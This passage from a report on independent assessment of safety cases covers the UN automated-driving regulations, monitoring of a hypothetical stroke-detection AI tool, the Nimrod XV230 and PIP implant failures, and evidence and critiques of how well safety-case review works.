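| Confirmatory tests | Supplies the results of its own virtual, track and road tests | May run further tests if its country chooses to |
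| Vehicles in use | Monitors them, records events and reports | Uses the reports to oversee continued compliance |

Two people or bodies may therefore examine the safety case. The outside assessor is the type-approval authority under Regulation No. 185, or an assessor designated by the country under the global text (Inside Global Tech, 2026). The independent reviewer examines the case earlier, but the draft did not specify whether that reviewer had to come from outside the company or what qualifications they needed. It also did not specify whether the reviewer had to be a person, a department or an organisation, a choice that IEC 61508 bases on integrity level.

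Authorities that grant approvals have to meet competence requirements, but those that merely accept another country's approval do not. A British delegate confirmed this, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, but an error by one authority can spread to every country that relies on its approval.

Once vehicles are on the road, makers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, driving outside the approved conditions, emergency manoeuvres, cybersecurity incidents and unauthorised modifications among the reportable events. Each vehicle must carry a data recorder. The texts also assume that the software does not learn while driving, so an assessor can at least find out which version was running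 when something went wrong.

Some systems rely on a fallback user, a person who must be ready to drive on request. The January draft required the vehicle to assess continuously whether this person was awake and correctly seated, but a person can meet both conditions while absorbed in a film. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed amendments that would require the vehicle to stop any films or similar distractions it supplies as soon as a handover begins. The amendments would also require the person to be in a position to operate the controls and to have shown an appropriate response, and would let the vehicle take back control if the person drove unsafely.

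Handover requests are easier to monitor than the stroke tool's silent errors. If the vehicle logs each request, the maker can count them and work out how often nobody responded. The logs still won't include requests that the system should have made but didn't.

Draft guidance recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* distinguishes safety performance indicators for the driving system from those for the maker's safety management system. The European Commission has tested some candidate indicators for the driving system on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The best was the distance to the vehicle ahead, which would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Near-crashes are more common than crashes, so a maker can use them to detect a change sooner. But the records come from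 people's driving, and automated vehicles may crash for different reasons. Normal driving is also so much more common than crashing that most warnings from such an indicator would be false.

### What critics say about the regulation

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adopting the global text but objected to much of it. It argued that nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver performs, so a maker can't know when it has met the standard. It also claimed that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for, and that the draft set no timetable or means of appeal. The Alliance would prefer American regulators to review documents and concentrate on vehicles already in use. Its members would benefit from lighter checks before sale, but its point about capacity matches the shortage of assessors elsewhere. Relying on later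 monitoring also means waiting for failures to happen, because the indicators work by counting them.

ETSC takes nearly the opposite view on who should set the standard. In comments on the EU's own rules for automated vehicles, it argued that regulators should set acceptable safety levels and makers should show that they meet them. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, which concerns driver-assistance systems, it complained that Europe has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving. Without one, each authority may see too few incidents to notice a pattern, just as a single hospital sees too few missed strokes.

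In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA called the regulations a beginning rather than a "definitive validation of this technology". It also warned regulators not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise these systems.

A British government paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 without matching assessments, and assessments without matching requirements. Japan has asked for work on systems in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. Investigators may be unable to reproduce such a model's error or trace its cause, so a maker could report a crash on time without being able to explain it. A working group has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

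### What an independent assessor can check

An assessor should start by reviewing the design of the monitoring, before any results exist. The assessor checks whether each assumption listed in the safety case has an indicator, then calculates how long each indicator would take to reveal a harmful change. If an indicator would take 15 years to reveal a harmful change for older women, the safety case shouldn't present it as a safeguard for them. The assessor can also test the alarm by adding invented errors to a copy of last year's data and seeing whether anyone responds.

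Access to raw data lets the assessor recalculate the indicators and look for missing cases. A report that the stroke tool missed five strokes in 790 scans could be misleading if the hospital dropped 60 patients whose records were incomplete. The assessor could trace those patients, or at least calculate what the error rate would be if several of them had had strokes.

**Incident classification** needs a separate check because companies can improve their figures by relabelling events. A maker might record a near-collision as a user's mistake, or a hospital might record a late treatment as a staffing problem. Two reviewers can reclassify a sample of incidents without seeing the original labels. If they examine 60 excluded incidents and find no errors, up to about 5% of all exclusions could still be wrong under the 3/n rule.

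The definition of an incident affects how much discretion a company has over what it reports. The Alliance complained that the January draft counted injuries needing "medical attention", which could include someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. A narrower definition would reduce paperwork, but someone would have to judge how serious each injury was, and that person would often work for the company.

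Thresholds can also change. The hospital might raise its limit from 1% to 1.5% after a bad month, perhaps for a good reason, such as a more sensitive follow-up scan that finds strokes previously overlooked. The assessor should see a dated record of the old and new limits, who approved the change and what data they had seen. Checking past results against both limits shows which alarms would not have been raised under the new one. A limit can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. If software compares each month with the previous three, the baseline worsens along with performance and a slow decline can go unnoticed, much as a series of individually acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable change.

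The assessor can pick several past breaches and find out what the owner did and how quickly. If nobody responded to an alarm, that is a defeater for every claim that relies on monitoring.

Outside assessors of frontier AI often can't make these checks, because most assessments rely on public information and products. The systems also change constantly, so a company's website may still show a favourable report on a version that is no longer in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important condition fails. They also propose combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with reviews after major releases or serious incidents and automated monitoring of the model's behaviour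 and settings.

### Whether anyone can assess a safety case that keeps changing

Supporters of continuously updated safety cases argue that fixed documents are worse because the one an assessor approves may describe an earlier version of the system. Live links let the assessor see the current evidence, and a Registry of earlier versions would show how the argument had developed. Lee and colleagues expect their approach to produce safety cases that outsiders can audit as the system changes.

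Updates to a safety case may come faster than anyone can review them. Six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week, took three months to assess DeepMind's safety case. If software had updated that case every night, about 90 versions would have appeared before they finished. An automated Validator would help the assessor work faster, but if it used the same template as the Builder, both could overlook the same missing hazard.

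One response is to assess the organisation instead of each version. In October 2026 the Netherlands presented a proposal, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, for an AI management system that would govern how car makers train, test, change and monitor their models. Authorities would not need to re-approve a model after each update. This approach could keep pace with frequent updates, but a well-run company can still release a bad model. The Alliance makes a related criticism of the UN texts, that regulating a company's processes does not establish a minimum level of safety.

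The disagreement is easier to resolve if the safety case separates evidence from reasoning. Software can reasonably add each week's error rate to an indicator whose definition, data source and threshold the assessor has already approved. But a person should have to review any change to a claim or threshold, and any decision to apply an old study to a new model, before it takes effect. An assessor could then review a few changes to the argument each month and spot-check the data.

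The software could also be allowed to withdraw confidence in a claim, but only the assessor could restore it. If the stroke tool's error rate exceeded its limit, the software would immediately mark the accuracy claim and every claim that depended on it as unsupported. This fits the proposal that audit findings lapse automatically, and a delay in the review would leave the hospital too cautious instead of too confident.

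Such a rule would also produce false alarms. With 30 independent indicators, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given period, the chance of at least one in that period is 79%. If every alarm switched the tool off, the hospital would soon want looser thresholds. It could instead agree on a graded response. An initial breach would start an urgent investigation, with extra checks on unflagged scans, and the hospital would switch the tool off if the investigation confirmed the problem or missed its deadline.

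## How well independent assessment has worked

The most detailed evidence about independent assessors comes from inquiries and lawsuits, which usually follow a disaster. This evidence can show why an assessor missed a danger, but not how often assessors prevent accidents, because a prevented accident rarely leads to an inquiry.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people aboard. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay inside the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air pipe.

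If so, nothing had broken. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* notes that the valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it were both operating as designed, so each would have passed a test on its own. The danger came from having them so close together, and the safety case was the best opportunity to notice that.

BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and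 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air pipe, was both open and unclassified. When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

Several statements in the safety case were also false:

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
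| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

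People who flew or repaired the aircraft could probably have corrected these claims. But very few people at the Nimrods' base knew the safety case existed, as Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in the speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

The people who worked on the safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the fleet had done much of its flying without the combination of conditions that destroyed XV230. British Aerospace had fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF began to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s.

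### What QinetiQ did as independent adviser

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It was separate from BAE and advised the ministry, so its independence would have looked strong on an organisation chart. The review found that QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports. QinetiQ had also never clarified its role, sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting, and failed to check that BAE's reports included evidence of how the risks would be reduced.

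The ministry's project team did not read the reports carefully and never properly appointed an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. It later classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to the review, BAE lulled both the team and QinetiQ into a false sense of security.

Separation from the manufacturer was the only component of independence that QinetiQ had in practice. It had access to the reports but did not read them. It presumably employed people who could have understood them, but its representative at the meeting was unprepared. It could have withheld its signature, but nobody had established what the signature meant. A careful reader would probably have noticed how many hazards were still open before reaching any difficult engineering question.

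A buyer can guard against careless approval with little effort by asking the assessor to list the documents they read, the hazards they examined in detail and the doubts they still have. Assessors have to think about their review to complete the list, though they can still lie on it.

### What changed after the review

BAE apologised and accepted responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures (*Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, 2009). The government accepted 80 of the Haddon-Cave report's 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave, statement of December 2009).

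The main result was the Military Aviation Authority, an independent regulator set up on 1 April 2010. It audits safety cases throughout an aircraft's service life. The commanders responsible for operating an aircraft now own its safety case, although manufacturers still supply the initial design safety case. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind authors that their job was to manage risk, not assume safety. The ministry refused because it thought a new name would cause confusion.

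The MAA External Audit Panel checked the regulator's progress in 2012. Its report, *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations*, records most of the regulator's new powers and procedures as complete, but the regulator had never had its full number of staff. The panel checked whether the ministry had done what it promised. It did not measure whether flying had become safer, or examine in detail whether safety cases had become shorter or more consistent.

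Some of the old problems persisted. According to the regulator's manual, the regulator's audits found that safety cases were poorly understood and that too many collected evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. The regulator commissioned a research project in response, which reported in October 2016, ten years after the crash.

These criticisms also predate the Nimrod safety case. In his inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, Lord Cullen quoted a former railway inspector who complained that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Cullen published his findings in 2001, the year BAE began work on the Nimrod safety case.

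### The PIP breast implants

QinetiQ did not read the material it had, while the case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) concerned whether the assessor had a duty to inspect. PIP made breast implants and appointed the notified body TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system so that it could sell them in the EU. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone.

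Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sought €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. She argued, according to Brick Court Chambers, that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have revealed that PIP was not using an approved silicone. According to the EU court's judgment, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected.

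Two German courts rejected the claim, and the country's highest civil court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what duties a notified body had under the directive then in force. The court ruled on 16 February 2017. According to the law firm CMS, it found no general obligation to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. The court added that a notified body had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. It also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them directly (Palmer and Campbell, 2017, *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*).

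National courts have since disagreed. Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017, but held in a separate case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The eight clean audits were weak evidence that the company was honest. Suppose that an honest company always passes an announced visit and that a fraudulent one, which has time to hide the wrong silicone, passes 95% of the time. Even if the visits were independent, a fraudulent company would pass all eight with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. Eight passes would then be only about 1.5 times as likely from an honest company as from a fraudulent one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.66). If a fraudulent company had only a 20% chance of passing a surprise check of its invoices, one pass would give a ratio of 5.

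EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to medical device makers at least once every five years. This is a clear improvement, but a company that started cheating just after a visit could continue for years.

Assessors of AI can make the same mistake. A notified body that reads the stroke tool developer's procedure for keeping test scans out of the training data learns only that the procedure exists. To find out whether the developer followed it, the body has to compare the training and test files or test the tool on its own scans. The Schmitt ruling suggests that regulators should write such checks into the assessor's duties instead of assuming that a conscientious assessor will do them.

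### What researchers have measured

Widespread use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries doesn't show that they work, since many companies write them because the law requires it. Feakins and colleagues point out that the main proposals for frontier AI safety cases justify the method partly by this use.

The most convincing evidence would be a fall in accidents. Suppose an industry has five serious accidents a year, and compulsory safety cases halve that number. Statisticians would need about nine years of records before the change and nine after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Over 18 years the industry would also change its equipment, training and workload, any of which could explain the fall.

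*Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, grew out of a workshop on a closely related problem, how to test whether software safety standards work. They observe that little is known about whether these standards work, or even what "work" should mean. A standard might work as written but not as companies apply it. They argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment, and an unplanned one if nobody collects the data needed to judge it. The workshop found that the main obstacles to such testing are the difficulty of obtaining historical data and finding suitable participants for experiments.

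*Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a NASA-sponsored report by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, draws on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. (Assurance cases include safety cases and similar arguments about other properties.) It identifies seven major benefits that supporters claim and sets out the evidence for and against each. The report is a useful summary of the arguments, but interviews and published experience can't establish how many accidents a safety case prevents, and people who write safety cases for a living have reasons to favor them.

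Reviewers can find faults in safety cases. William Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Jacob Pease found fallacious reasoning in real safety cases they examined for *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Their finding doesn't show what share of the faults an ordinary reviewer would catch.

A controlled experiment on software inspection gives some idea of what helps assessors. In *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* (1995), Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili asked 48 graduate students, in teams of three, to inspect two software specifications with known faults. Some reviewers used their own judgement, some had a general checklist, and some had instructions for finding one class of fault. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than those with no method. Reviewers with specific instructions found more faults overall, and were no worse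 at finding faults outside their assigned class. Team meetings produced no net gain, because teams lost about as many faults that individuals had already found as they discovered new ones. The participants were students inspecting requirements, not safety arguments, so the results are suggestive at best for professional assessors.

Researchers could run a similar trial on safety cases. Suppose reviewers find 40% of planted flaws when they read a safety case in the usual way, and 55% when told to show that the system is unsafe. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the trial needs about 28 reviewers in each group. If each reviewer spends a week, the trial would take more than a year of expert time, which a government or a large AI company could afford. It would show which kind of review finds more flaws, but not whether developers then fix them.

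The claim that independent review of safety cases makes systems safer rests mainly on expert opinion. In 2017, for example, Haddon-Cave repeated a dozen common failings of military safety cases, including that they were too long, were written by people with little practical knowledge of the equipment, and were audited only for process. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He had investigated a failure in unusual detail, but he hadn't compared safety cases with an alternative.

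### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, published the best-known criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argues that people interpret evidence to fit their goals, so an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and will tend to read ambiguous results favourably. The designers already believe in their design, so another argument in its favour adds little. Leveson proposes that safety engineers try to show that the system is unsafe instead.

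Nimrod fits this description well. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, and warned that diagrams encourage this when their top goal is to show that a system is safe. He shared the concerns of John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two leading developers of the safety-case method at the University of York, who said that safety-case writers should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". Two of the method's own developers therefore agree with part of Leveson's criticism.

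The remedy also has some experimental support. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views on the death penalty to judge research about it. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. They became less biased when the researchers told them to ask whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had pointed in the opposite direction. The participants were students rather than engineers working to deadlines, but the study suggests that a specific instruction to consider the opposite works better than an appeal to objectivity.

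Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include the search Leveson wants. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute proposed in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015) that confidence should grow only as engineers identify and eliminate reasons for doubt. Assurance 2.0 uses defeaters and counter-cases for the same purpose, as in the outside review of DeepMind's safety case. Kelly argued in 2008 that a safety-case regime needs people skilled at challenging the argument as well as people who can write it, and that industry often overlooked the challengers.

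Another reply is that Leveson's approach also ends in an argument. If engineers try hard to show that the stroke tool is unsafe and find nothing, the hospital still has to decide whether their search was good enough. The engineers would have to explain where they looked, what they would have expected to find and why the remaining risk is acceptable, which is close to writing a safety case.

The Nimrod case supports both sides. BAE had listed the hazard that later proved fatal, so the search for dangers partly succeeded. Under Assurance 2.0, an open defeater against the fire claim would have left the top claim unsupported, and nobody could properly have signed it off. But the ministry's team eventually dealt with the hazard by labelling it "Tolerable", and a team in a hurry can close a defeater just as easily. Leveson's remedy is therefore most useful when someone other than the author searches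 for dangers and must agree before a defeater is closed.

More recently, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases for frontier AI have bad effects on how developers reason, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They concede that a safety case written only to justify a release could become what Haddon-Cave called "paper safety".

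### Whether other methods would do better

The programme with the best record has strict, prescriptive rules that tell developers exactly what to do. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) describes this programme, SUBSAFE, which the US Navy created after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. The comparison has no control group, but the difference is large. SUBSAFE also has a narrow aim, to keep water out of the hull and let a flooded submarine recover, and engineers can inspect every weld and valve that matters for it.

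Fairness and override have no such list of parts, but rules could help with both. A legislature or regulator could set the largest acceptable gap in missed strokes, so that developers couldn't each choose a convenient threshold. But a bad rule can lock in the wrong measure, as New York's Local Law 144 did by looking only at selection rates. For override, a rule could limit the length of night shifts or forbid extra paperwork for doctors who disagree with the tool, but it couldn't make a doctor notice a faint stroke. The Boeing 737 MAX met its certification rules even though its design relied on a false assumption about what pilots would notice.

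Rules also become outdated. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, British workplace safety law before 1974 consisted largely of rules that lawmakers had added after accidents, and keeping them up to date with technology was impractical. This would probably be even harder for AI, which changes much faster than factory machinery did.

**Certification by testing** would suit fairness better than it would suit override. A public laboratory could collect scans of 680 confirmed strokes from each group once and test every company's tool on them. Comparing two groups would then take 1,360 strokes in total, rather than the 13,600 needed if ten developers each collected their own. Hospitals could also compare the results directly. However, the scans might not represent a particular hospital's patients, which is a risk with any shared test set.

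A laboratory could also run a standard study of how well doctors catch each tool's errors. This would identify displays that mislead most doctors, but each hospital would still need evidence from its own shifts.

Liability makes whoever caused the harm pay for it, so a developer has a reason to look for dangers that no rule or test covers. It works best when the victim knows what went wrong and the company can pay, but neither condition is reliably met. PIP was insolvent, and Schmitt waited nine years after her operation for a final ruling.

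Fairness claims are also hard to prove in individual cases. Suppose the stroke tool misses 8 of 100 strokes in women but would miss only 6 if it worked as well for them as for men. The gap harms two of the eight women, but nobody can tell which two, so each has only a 25% chance of having been harmed by it. A court that requires each woman to prove that the gap more likely than not caused her harm would reject all eight claims.

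EU member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026. It covers software and lets courts presume a defect or its causal link to the harm in some technically complex cases. That could help a patient whose stroke the tool missed. But the directive does not count discrimination alone as damage, so it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased program. When override fails, the developer can also try to shift liability to the doctor.

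Lawmakers could extend liability to assessors. A firm that might have to compensate patients would be more likely to read the reports before signing. It might also charge more, avoid new kinds of system or word its conclusions so cautiously that the hospital learned little from them. A narrower rule would hold assessors liable only for checks they falsely claimed to have made. That would discourage them from signing without reading the reports, but it might not have helped Schmitt, who complained that nobody had required the right checks.
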